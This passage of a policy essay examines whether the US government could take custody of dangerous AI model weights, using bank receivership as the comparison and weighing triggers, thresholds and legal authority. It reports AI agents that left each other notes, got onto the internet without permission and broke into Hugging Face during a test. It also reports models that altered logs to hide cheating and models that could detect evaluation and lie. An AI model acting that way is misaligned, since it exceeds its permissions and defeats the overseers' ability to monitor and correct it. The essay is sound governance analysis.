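Much of the procedure for taking over a failed bank would also work for an AI developer. A custodian would need to move at least as fast as the FDIC, because weights can leave a company faster than deposits can. It would want to keep the business open, since many customers depend on older models that raise no concern. It would also need legal authority to exercise the directors' powers, so that it could give engineers orders on the first evening without the chief executive's agreement. Congress would have to enact these powers before an emergency, as it did for banks and, six weeks before the government took them over, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Legislating in advance might be even more useful for AI, because a statute could require developers to keep a current list of where their weights are and who can unlock them.

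Model weights differ from a failed bank's balance sheet in ways that make the comparison harder. Some differences only change how a takeover should be designed, but others remove the reason takeovers work for banks.

### The missing $5 billion

A bank usually goes into receivership because it has lost money. Suppose its books show $100 billion of loans and bonds and $95 billion of deposits, which leaves the owners $5 billion on paper. If the loans and bonds are worth only $90 billion, the bank has lost $10 billion. The first $5 billion of that loss wipes out the owners' stake, and the other $5 billion is money the bank owes depositors but can't pay.

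Who bears the shortfall depends on insurance, which covers each depositor up to $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). If every deposit is under the limit, the FDIC's fund pays out $95 billion, collects $90 billion from the assets and loses $5 billion. If insurance covers only $57 billion of the deposits, the FDIC pays that amount and takes the place of the depositors it has paid. All deposits have the same rank in the order of payment set out in the FDIC's *Dividends from Failed Banks*, so the FDIC and the uninsured depositors each recover about 94.7 cents on the dollar, ignoring the receiver's costs. The fund loses $3 billion and the uninsured depositors lose $2 billion. Those depositors may wait several years for the rest of their money, according to the FDIC's *Priority of Payments and Timing*. Other creditors and the shareholders get nothing.

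If officials invoke the systemic risk exception, the fund bears the $2 billion as well. The FDIC estimates that in 2023 it absorbed $16.7 billion that uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would otherwise have lost. Other banks repaid this in eight quarterly installments, and the FDIC (2025) reduced the last one because its estimate of the loss had fallen.

At every stage of a bank failure, somebody can state the loss in dollars, and a payment of $5 billion would make the depositors whole. A dangerous AI developer may have no shortfall, and may be earning record revenue from the model that alarms officials. Its owners would lose something valuable in a takeover, whereas the failed bank's owners had already lost their stake before the receiver arrived. No payment to the developer would remove the danger. Most of the people at risk have no relationship with the company,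 no insurance fund to cover them, and no fixed limit on what they could lose.

Nobody can currently estimate the probability that a model will cause a given amount of damage in a way that its developer's accountants would have to accept. With such an estimate, expected harm could be counted as a debt. A 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would add a $10 billion liability to the developer's books, and a large enough liability would make the developer insolvent, like a failed bank.

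The analogy to a failed bank doesn't justify taking custody of model weights, because insolvency is the reason a bank's owners must give up control, and a developer's accounts provide no equivalent reason. Officials would instead need evidence of danger, which has no accepted measure comparable to a bank's capital ratio. A similar legal process could still work without insolvency. FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while their official capital was above the critical threshold, using other grounds that Congress had listed, and an AI statute could list danger as a ground. But the government should expect the owners of a profitable company to ask for far more compensation than the owners of a failed bank.

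### A file that copies in 13 minutes

A copied set of model weights works as well as the original, but a copied loan file gives its holder no right to collect the debt. A loan has one legal owner at a time, and once the FDIC becomes receiver, the borrower owes the money to the receiver, even if a banker kept a photocopy of the file.

Copying is also quick. One terabyte, roughly the size of the largest openly published models, is 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary in a data center, carries 10 billion bits a second, so the transfer takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Overhead would slow it somewhat, and a careful developer would limit outgoing traffic, but a 100-gigabit link would need only 80 seconds. An FDIC closing that runs from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday lasts 63 hours, long enough to make more than 280 copies one after another over the slower link. Employees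 would have the best chance of doing this. Barnett expects that a developer could extract weights from its own secured hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

The government could act just as quickly. A receiver's technicians could copy the whole file in 14 minutes, but they could do almost nothing with the file alone. If the developer encrypted the weights, the receiver would need the key. It would also need the program that runs the model and the settings that divide the work among chips, neither of which is in the file. A GPU with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a fifth of a terabyte, so the receiver would need at least six of them to answer one question, and many thousands to serve a large developer's customers. It would also need the engineers who can repair the system when it breaks, and they may be away for the weekend or have resigned.

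Even a running copy might behave differently from the developer's own system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, often called scaffolding, and that their abilities and risks come partly from this software and the computing power used to run them. For example, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, does better on many tasks when given more time to work before answering. A receiver who tested bare weights on six GPUs could therefore underestimate what the model did when the developer ran it.

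Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that regulation should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models, as it often does in finance and insurance. Their reasoning also applies to takeovers, though they do not propose any. The FDIC takes over the whole bank, including its systems and contracts, and can direct its staff. A custodian who took only the weights would have the one part of the business that is easy to copy, without most of what makes the weights useful.

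A legal transfer is enough to take over a failed bank's loans but not a company's model weights, because weights can be copied. The loans belong to the receiver as soon as the law transfers them, and borrowers and courts will act on that. A law could transfer control of weights just as quickly, but it would not affect the copies on anyone's servers. The custodian would therefore need authority over the company's staff, keys and networks as well as its files, and it would have to restrict outgoing traffic before telling the company why it had come.

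### Customers and buyers

A failed bank owes its depositors money, and another bank can take over that debt. A model's users mostly have contracts for a service. If the service stops, a subscriber might be due a $20 refund. A refund would not help a hospital that has built its record-keeping around the model. The hospital needs the model or a substitute that works with its software, but its contract may give it no right to continued access.

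Users also have much less reason to panic than depositors. Depositors rush to withdraw because the first in line get all their money, while the last may get 94.7 cents on the dollar. One customer's heavier use of a model does not cause losses for the others. The urgency in a government takeover would come from the risk that someone copies the weights and from the danger the model poses.

This difference affects only how the statute is designed. An AI statute would need to rank who keeps access if the custodian lacks the chips or staff to serve everyone, whereas a bank statute ranks who gets paid. The custodian could also keep older models running while it shut off the dangerous one, so many customers might notice little change.

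Finding a buyer is a more serious problem. The FDIC wants to sell a failed bank quickly, and it can nearly always do so at some price, because even a bad loan is worth buying at a large enough discount. First Citizens bought Silicon Valley Bank's loans at a discount. But a discount doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Selling the model passes the danger to the buyer, and the highest bidder might be the one with the most use for the model's dangerous ability.

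Some sales would still be reasonable. A rival that already had an equally capable model would gain little from a second one, and the custodian could safely sell the developer's office buildings or older models. But receivership doesn't work as a template for the dangerous model itself, because it is designed to end in a sale or a liquidation. Conservatorship fits better, but it can drag on for years without a prescribed ending, as it has for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so an AI statute would have to provide one. The custodian might return the weights once the developer could secure them, keep them in government hands or destroy them, although nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model is gone.

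### Knowing how to make another

A developer that loses its weights can train new ones, whereas a failed bank's managers cannot recreate the loans the FDIC takes. This limits what custody can achieve, even if the custodian finds every copy of the weights.

Model weights contain only part of the knowledge that went into training them. An engineer who studies them can work out the model's size and how its layers fit together, but can't recover the full training data or the hundreds of failed experiments that taught the developer which settings to avoid. That knowledge is in the company's code, its records and the memories of its staff. A custodian could lock up the code and records, but employees would still remember what they had learned.

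This know-how matters more for some kinds of model than for others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, the amount of computation used in training explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Know-how counted for much more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjustment for release date, a developer's more efficient models (at the 90th percentile) used computation about 41 times as efficiently as its less efficient ones (at the 10th). So even a team with all the company's knowledge may not repeat its best result on the first try.

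These figures rest mainly on one test, and the researchers estimated computation from each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which captures little of the reinforcement learning that has since become more important. But if the finding about the frontier still holds, a developer that loses its weights but keeps its data centers has kept what matters most for building a frontier model. It could start training again the next day and have a replacement within months, so custody would need to come with a halt order.

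A halt order against one company would not stop its competitors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between first and tenth equaled between four and five months of progress. The gap may have widened since then, but if it has not, a rival could match a seized model in less than half a year without stealing anything.

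### What a second run would cost

Over time, repeating a training run also becomes affordable for organizations that could not have paid for the original. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so reaching a given level of capability takes less computation each year. Barnett cites estimates that the required computation falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. Repeating a $1 billion run a year later would cost about $333 million at the low estimate and about $17 million at the high one.

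The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's guess of about 4 and an estimate of 3 that other researchers derived from the falling price of running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a single 2024 study.

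The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. For each of a series of scores on a capability index, it tracked the least computation any model had used to reach that score and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was almost 60. The author, taking other research into account, estimated a factor of 20.

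Two other estimates fall in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the factor at about 6. Ho later raised his best guess to 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he tried to account for all training, including the later stages.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Cost of repeating a $1 billion run a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, pre-training only | 3 | $333 million |
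| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | $167 million to $500 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (range 1 to 50) | $167 million ($20 million to $1 billion) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) | $100 million ($20 million to $500 million) |
| MIRI, measured | 16 to 60 | $17 million to $63 million |
| MIRI, overall judgment | 20 (80% interval 2 to 200) | $50 million ($5 million to $500 million) |

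None of these numbers is reliable, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use and few models have been tested on the same benchmarks over many years. Ho and colleagues based a crucial step on only three families of models from Meta, one of which implied a yearly factor of 20 and the others 4 or 5. The full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives results for individual scores that range from 2 to about 30,000. When a reader objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, the author removed both. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The objection therefore mattered less than the reader had thought, but removing only two of at least 80 models still lowered the headline figure by almost a quarter.

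The high estimates probably overstate how cheaply somebody could copy a seized model. They include gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI describes an early case where the small model kept 97 percent of the larger one's capabilities for about 3 percent of the computation. A custodian who cut off access to a dangerous model before its release would prevent rivals from distilling it, although its developer might already have saved many outputs. Newer models may also do well on a test because their developers trained them for it, and a cheap model with the same score might lack the ability that made the original dangerous.

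Low-budget training runs may also benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured improvement to methods that help most in large runs. In one of its comparisons, according to Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A $17 million repeat would be a fairly small run. If this result holds for frontier models, which are far larger than any the experiments tested, the cheapest repeats will be harder than the yearly averages suggest.

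Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, which would lower the range to between $13 million and $256 million. But these sums cover only the computation in a successful run, and anyone repeating it would also have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts.

The rate could change if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether this could make progress accelerate without more chips or researchers. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of all simulations, in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the slowest fifth. So if the higher estimates in the table are right, next year's gains could be larger than last year's. Custody might slow progress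 a little if the developer had been using the seized model for its own research.

Custody, then, mainly delays others in building a comparable model. The delay might be only a few months for a rival with its own chips and expertise, but longer for someone with less money. If training costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, a $1 billion run will cost $100 million after about 25 months. If they fall by a factor of 60, that takes less than seven months. The delay would be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws a dangerous model could exploit, or if Congress used it to extend the restrictions to other developers.

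## What evidence would justify a takeover, and who should decide?

Whether a delay of some months justifies a takeover depends on how dangerous the model is, and officials have no standard measure of that danger. Bank regulators, by contrast, have the capital ratio, which is flawed but which every bank reports and accountants can check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that its plan for overriding state law was far more developed than the measurement methods and thresholds on which everything else depended. Karnofsky (2024) writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades. Officials who had to act sooner would rely on some mix of test results, actual harm, loss of control, stolen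 weights and a developer's defiance of earlier orders.

### Possible triggers

The earliest evidence would come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which a developer can run on a checkpoint months before release. These count how many attack-related tasks a model completes, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. But a high score shows what a model can do under test conditions, and the model may behave very differently in use. OpenAI measured how often one of its models tried to break into the surrounding computer systems during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. The same weights might therefore pass or fail depending on the set-up, and in a dispute each side would argue for the set-up that suited it.

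Evaluations are also easy to game. A developer can test halfheartedly or hire the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic (2026) calls the second practice "evaluator shopping" in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for legislation, and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random. The model itself may also distort the results. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that could detect when it was being tested, so its evaluators could not rule out that it was lying to them. OpenAI has since found that models that had cheated on a task sometimes tried to alter their outputs or logs so that the evaluator would not notice. OpenAI could see this because the models' written reasoning mentioned it explicitly, and a model whose reasoning did not would be much harder to catch.

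Harm is easier to establish, but only after it has happened. In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe. The bill defined this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

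This threshold depends on a forecast of 50 deaths, whereas a capital ratio can be measured. The forecast would probably rely on the same evaluations, and the reported wording doesn't specify how likely the deaths must be to count as a "risk". A bill that required actual deaths would rarely trigger a takeover by mistake, but it would never have triggered one so far. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed involved $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Waiting for harm would also make the decision depend partly on luck, because a model that breaks into a hospital's network and leaves has shown the same ability as one that switches off the ventilators.

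Loss of control can trigger a takeover before anyone gets hurt, depending on how it is defined. If it means any action outside the limits a developer set, the trigger may be met every week, because models routinely exceed their permissions in small ways. Anthropic's framework is much narrower, and counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That trigger would be met earlier, but usually only the developer can observe the deception, and it can avoid finding any by not searching thoroughly.

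The theft of a model's weights is a poor reason for the government to take custody of that model, because the thief still has a working copy. Theft is better evidence about the developer, since a company that has lost one model may lose the next. False alarms are likely here too, because a criminal can claim to hold weights to extort money, and a rival might spread the claim to get a competitor shut down. A trigger based on poor security would let the government act sooner. Anthropic's framework would have developers hire people to attack their defenses and tell the government what kinds of weaknesses they found.

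Defiance of a halt order is the most reliable of these triggers and the one most closely tied to custody, but it comes late because the government must first issue an order. A developer that keeps training after such an order has shown that milder measures do not work on it. The law would need to distinguish defiance from challenging the order in court, which a developer must be free to do. It would also need to stop officials from creating a pretext for a takeover by issuing an order that nobody could obey in time.

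### How sure is sure enough?

Most of these triggers give officials a probability rather than a fact, so they need to know how high a probability should move them. Let *p* be the probability that a model causes a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, *L* the loss, *s* the share of the loss that intervention would avert and *C* the cost of intervening. Intervention is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*.

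Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a takeover would avert half of that, and the takeover would cost $10 billion in lost business, compensation and slower research. The threshold is then $10 billion divided by $500 billion, or 2 percent. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a takeover would cost $10 billion and avert half of a $1 trillion loss. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of that loss is above 2 percent. This threshold rises to 20 percent if the loss is only $100 billion, or if the takeover averts only a twentieth of the $1 trillion loss, which could happen if copies of the weights have already escaped or a rival is about to train an equally dangerous model. The cost should also include the chance that a government uses the power against a company it dislikes. If that brings the cost to $50 billion,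 the original 2 percent threshold becomes 10 percent.

Two percent sounds easy to reach, but even a good test says less than it seems to. Take 1,000 frontier models, of which 1 percent, or 10, are truly dangerous. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so an alarm means roughly a 15 percent chance of real danger:

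(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

Fifteen percent is well above 2 percent, so under the rule officials should take over the model, although they will be wrong more than five times in six. We accept this sort of result from smoke detectors, but it is much harder to accept when each false alarm costs $10 billion and a company loses control of its main product. A single alarm is enough under this rule only because the assumed loss is so large. It would not be enough if the loss were below about $130 billion.

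The share of models that are dangerous to begin with is the most important figure and the most disputed. Someone who thinks one model in a thousand is dangerous should take the same alarm to mean a 1.8 percent chance of danger, just under the threshold. Someone who thinks one in ten is dangerous should take it to mean a 67 percent chance. Better tests would narrow this gap, but a model that hides its abilities would undo some of the improvement. If the test caught only 30 percent of dangerous models, an alarm would mean about a 6 percent chance of danger, and a model with a clean result would have a 0.7 percent chance of being dangerous, up from 0.1 percent.

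The rule also compares a takeover with doing nothing, which is seldom the only alternative. Suppose an order to stop training and running the model would avert 45 percent of the loss for $2 billion. Custody would avert another 5 percent of the loss for another $8 billion, which would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above 16 percent. On these numbers, one alarm justifies the order but not custody.

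### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can use tools and pursue a task over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an internal research model on computers meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. Agents that could not solve their tasks got online, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give enough detail to establish who knew what, and when.

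| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, agents left notes for one another and got onto the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI found that somebody had gained administrator control of a shared internal service and took it offline | Security leaders, who did not realize how far the agents were cooperating |
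| July 7–13 | Hacking tests resumed; agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect them to Hugging Face and say so publicly | Everyone, by July 21 |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI locked down the weights by July 23, stopped related training on July 25 and found one more checkpoint on July 29 | OpenAI |

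A trigger based on harm would not have fired, because nobody died and the known damage was far below $1 billion. A trigger based on weight theft or defiance of a government order would not have fired either, because the incident, as OpenAI describes it, was not a theft of weights, and the company had no order to defy. OpenAI reports that breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores, so an official who watched only test scores would have missed the most alarming thing the model did.

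A trigger based on loss of control, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, would have been met in late May, or on June 27 at the latest. Anthropic's definition would not have been met at all, because it requires an injury and there was none. The clause on deception might have covered some of the agents' behavior, but a legal dispute over whether it did could have outlasted the incident. The framework also gives developers 15 days to report. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as reportable, it could have waited until July 12 to tell the government, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

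A halt order in late May might have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. By June 27, an order to stop running the model would have worked, but an order that covered only training would probably have been too late, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, which is inference.

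Custody would also have worked if the custodian had declined to run the model, but it is hard to see what it would have added, since OpenAI stopped once it decided to. Its own engineers overlooked a checkpoint for six days after the lockdown, and outside officials would have known less about where to look. In June, OpenAI lacked someone who both understood the warning and had the authority to act on it. The case for custody would have been much stronger if the company had known what the agents were doing and refused to shut them down.

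OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from OpenAI. It asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The June 27 decision falls outside that period, so officials considering a takeover would want to choose for themselves which dates an analysis covers.

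### One official, several agencies or a judge

A single official can decide fastest, and the United States recently tried something close to letting one do so. In June 2026, Anthropic took its best models offline because of export controls that came after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, calling the government's approach "very ad hoc". The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February, so the company had some reason to wonder whether safety was the only motive. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), by two lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. The danger from the model may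 have been real, but an official who can act alone does not have to persuade anyone that it was, and the public has little way to tell a good reason from a pretext.

Congress chose a slower process for large financial firms in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. For most of them, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend a takeover, and the Treasury secretary must then decide after consulting the president. If the firm objects, the secretary must ask a federal court in Washington, under seal, to authorize the takeover. The judge has 24 hours to rule and may consider only whether the secretary was arbitrary in finding that the firm is a financial company and is in default or in danger of it. If the judge doesn't rule in time, the government wins automatically. Nobody used this power in the fifteen years after the act passed, so we can only guess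 how quickly the process would work in a crisis.

Requiring a second agency to agree would greatly reduce false alarms if the two agencies judged independently. Suppose each used its own test, with the same error rates as before, and their mistakes were unrelated. Among 1,000 models, they would both flag only two or three safe ones, and a model flagged by both would have a 77 percent chance of being dangerous. They would miss about two of the ten dangerous models instead of one. But two agencies that read the same evaluation report will make the same mistakes, so the second approval would add little except delay. An AI version of Title II should therefore give the second agency its own access to the model.

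Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a federal judge in Washington could order a model suspended, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The rest of the federal government would be barred from suspending development, deployment or internal use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised changes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court route in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the aim was to let Commerce seek an order against a model with dangerous capabilities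 and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment.

Requiring a judge's approval protects the developer against a vindictive official, but a hearing takes time and may warn the company. Because an employee can copy the weights in 13 minutes, a request for custody would have to stay secret until the order took effect. The standard of proof is also a problem, since judges in civil cases usually ask whether something is more likely than not. Under that standard, a judge would deny a request to seize a model with a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, although the decision rule might call for action at 2 percent. A statute could avoid this by telling the court to decide whether the risk exceeds a stated level.

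*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American AI policy group ARI, gives both officials and a court a role. Senior officials in offices named by statute could halt a model's development or use immediately, or recall the model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" is a lower standard than "more likely than not." The order would also lapse if the court took too long to rule, whereas under Title II a court's delay favors the government.

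For a halt, this seems the best of the designs, because officials could act without waiting for a hearing and a mistaken order would delay the developer by only a few days. Custody is harder to undo, because the government may have kept a copy of the weights even if the order lapses on the fourth day and the developer gets them back. A fair compromise would let officials stop the model and freeze the weights on their own authority for 72 hours, but require a second agency and a judge to agree before anyone removed or copied the weights.

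### Should a trigger be binding?

Prompt corrective action exists because bank supervisors delayed when they were allowed to. AI officials would also be tempted to wait, because most alarms turn out to be false, stopping is expensive and visible, and the developer will have a plausible explanation. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar choice on a smaller scale on June 27 and let the test continue. A purely discretionary power is also of little use under an administration that does not want to use it, and CNA reports that President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

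But a binding trigger works only if its measure is accurate. If the law forced officials to seize every model that failed the illustrative test, they would seize about 50 safe models for every 9 dangerous ones. Developers would respond by avoiding any test that could make them lose the company, and the government would then know less than it does now. Developers could do this because, unlike banks, which must keep calculating their capital, they have a lot of freedom over how hard they look for dangerous abilities.

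Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. That would restrain a hostile official, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger that the evaluator had missed. This is why ARI wants an emergency power for threats that the existing standards did not anticipate.

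It is probably better to require officials to decide whether to take custody than to require them to take it. After a failed evaluation or a loss of control, they would have to investigate within days and, in the meantime, either stop the model from running or explain in writing why not. Defying a valid halt order could create a presumption in favor of custody, because proving defiance doesn't depend on disputed science. Wasil and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which events activate an emergency plan, and holding regular drills. Drills would show whether the person who receives the first alert knows whom to call.

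Officials would still have to choose the thresholds, and waiting for better evidence has a drawback that the simple decision rule leaves out. The share of the loss that a takeover can avert shrinks as copies spread and training gets cheaper. If that share falls from a half to a tenth while officials gather evidence, the threshold in the original example rises from 2 percent to 10 percent, so they may end up less justified in acting even though they are more certain of the danger. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to recognize the point of no return, and recommends erring on the side of early action. That is sound advice for measures that a government can reverse, such as halting a run or freezing the weights, but it is a weaker argument for custody, where an early mistake does much more harm.

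## Which laws and bills would allow it?

As of early December 2026, no American statute lists a dangerous AI model as a ground for stopping a training run or taking custody of the weights. To do either, officials would have to adapt a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as military supply or foreign sanctions. They did something similar in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline, though it kept the weights. The main bills before Congress would give such an order a firmer legal basis, but they too would leave the developer in control of its weights.

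### Laws written for other emergencies

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president steer private industry for the "national defense", a phrase that Congress has since widened to cover many civilian emergencies. Only Titles I, III and VII of the original seven survive, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. The 2019 renewal of those three ran until September 2025, although a few provisions of Title VII are permanent. A president could therefore rely on Title I in December 2026 only if Congress had extended it again.

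Title I contains the broadest language. The president may put government contracts ahead of private ones and may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary. The memorandum describes two ways to control AI with these powers. The government could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its safety conditions, or order the other companies to put different work ahead of their frontier models. Either could halt a training run, since a developer without chips can't train, but neither would give the government any weights. Both would also reverse the act's usual purpose of getting things made. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used Title I to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, and no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

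Title III lets the government pay companies to produce more, which doesn't help to stop training. Title VII is more useful. Under section 705, the president can demand information by regulation or subpoena, and in 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report who held the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a government custodian would want the same information. Section 708, which is permanent, gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The memorandum suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pause or on how fast to increase the size of training runs, but a company could still refuse to join.

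The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions, lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency, but only if they involve a foreign country or national and the threat comes at least in substantial part from abroad. He could use it to stop a developer from selling access to foreign customers, but it would mostly not cover an American company training its own model in Texas. The act also exempts "informational materials", and no court has settled whether model weights count. The president may confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from the foreigners responsible.

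Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an older emergency law, comes nearer to allowing physical custody. It lets a president who has proclaimed a national emergency close, or take control of, devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. Computers emit such waves, so a government lawyer could argue that the section covers a data center. No president has ever used the section, and according to the memorandum, none is likely to use it for AI. Even if that argument succeeded, the government would get only the machines and would still need the keys to any encrypted weights on them.

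Existing law makes it easier to preserve weights or destroy them. A company that deletes evidence to obstruct a federal investigation commits a crime, so opening an investigation can have much the same effect as a preservation order. Agents with a search warrant could also copy weights as evidence, but they would need probable cause to believe that somebody had committed a crime, and the company would normally keep its own copy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy models as part of settlements. Perez reports that in 2021 the photo app company Everalbum had 90 days to delete the face data it had taken without consent and every model it had built from that data, and had to swear to each deletion under penalty of perjury. The FTC was punishing the misuse of data in that case. To have a frontier model destroyed because it was dangerous, the FTC would have to persuade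 a court that releasing the model was an unfair or deceptive practice.

### Could the president act without a statute?

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a national steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer appointed the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to seize them.

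Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep production going. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had followed neither. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, which lapsed in 1953. The government's lawyers had dismissed its procedure as too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. The other, part of the 1948 draft law, is still law and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for military supplies. It might conceivably cover a developer that refused to supply the armed forces, but it would not cover a developer just because its model was too dangerous to run.

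Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was strongest when he acted with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acted against its will. If Congress had been silent, the president's power would depend on the circumstances. Jackson put Truman in the weakest position because Congress had provided other procedures for labor disputes and, in 1947, had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in such disputes.

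A president who seized weights today would argue that Congress has been silent on AI and that the emergency left no time to ask. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted such silence as enough. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. Presidents have no comparable history of seizing software. A developer could also point out that when Congress wanted officials to take over banks, or Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it passed detailed laws that set out grounds and procedures.

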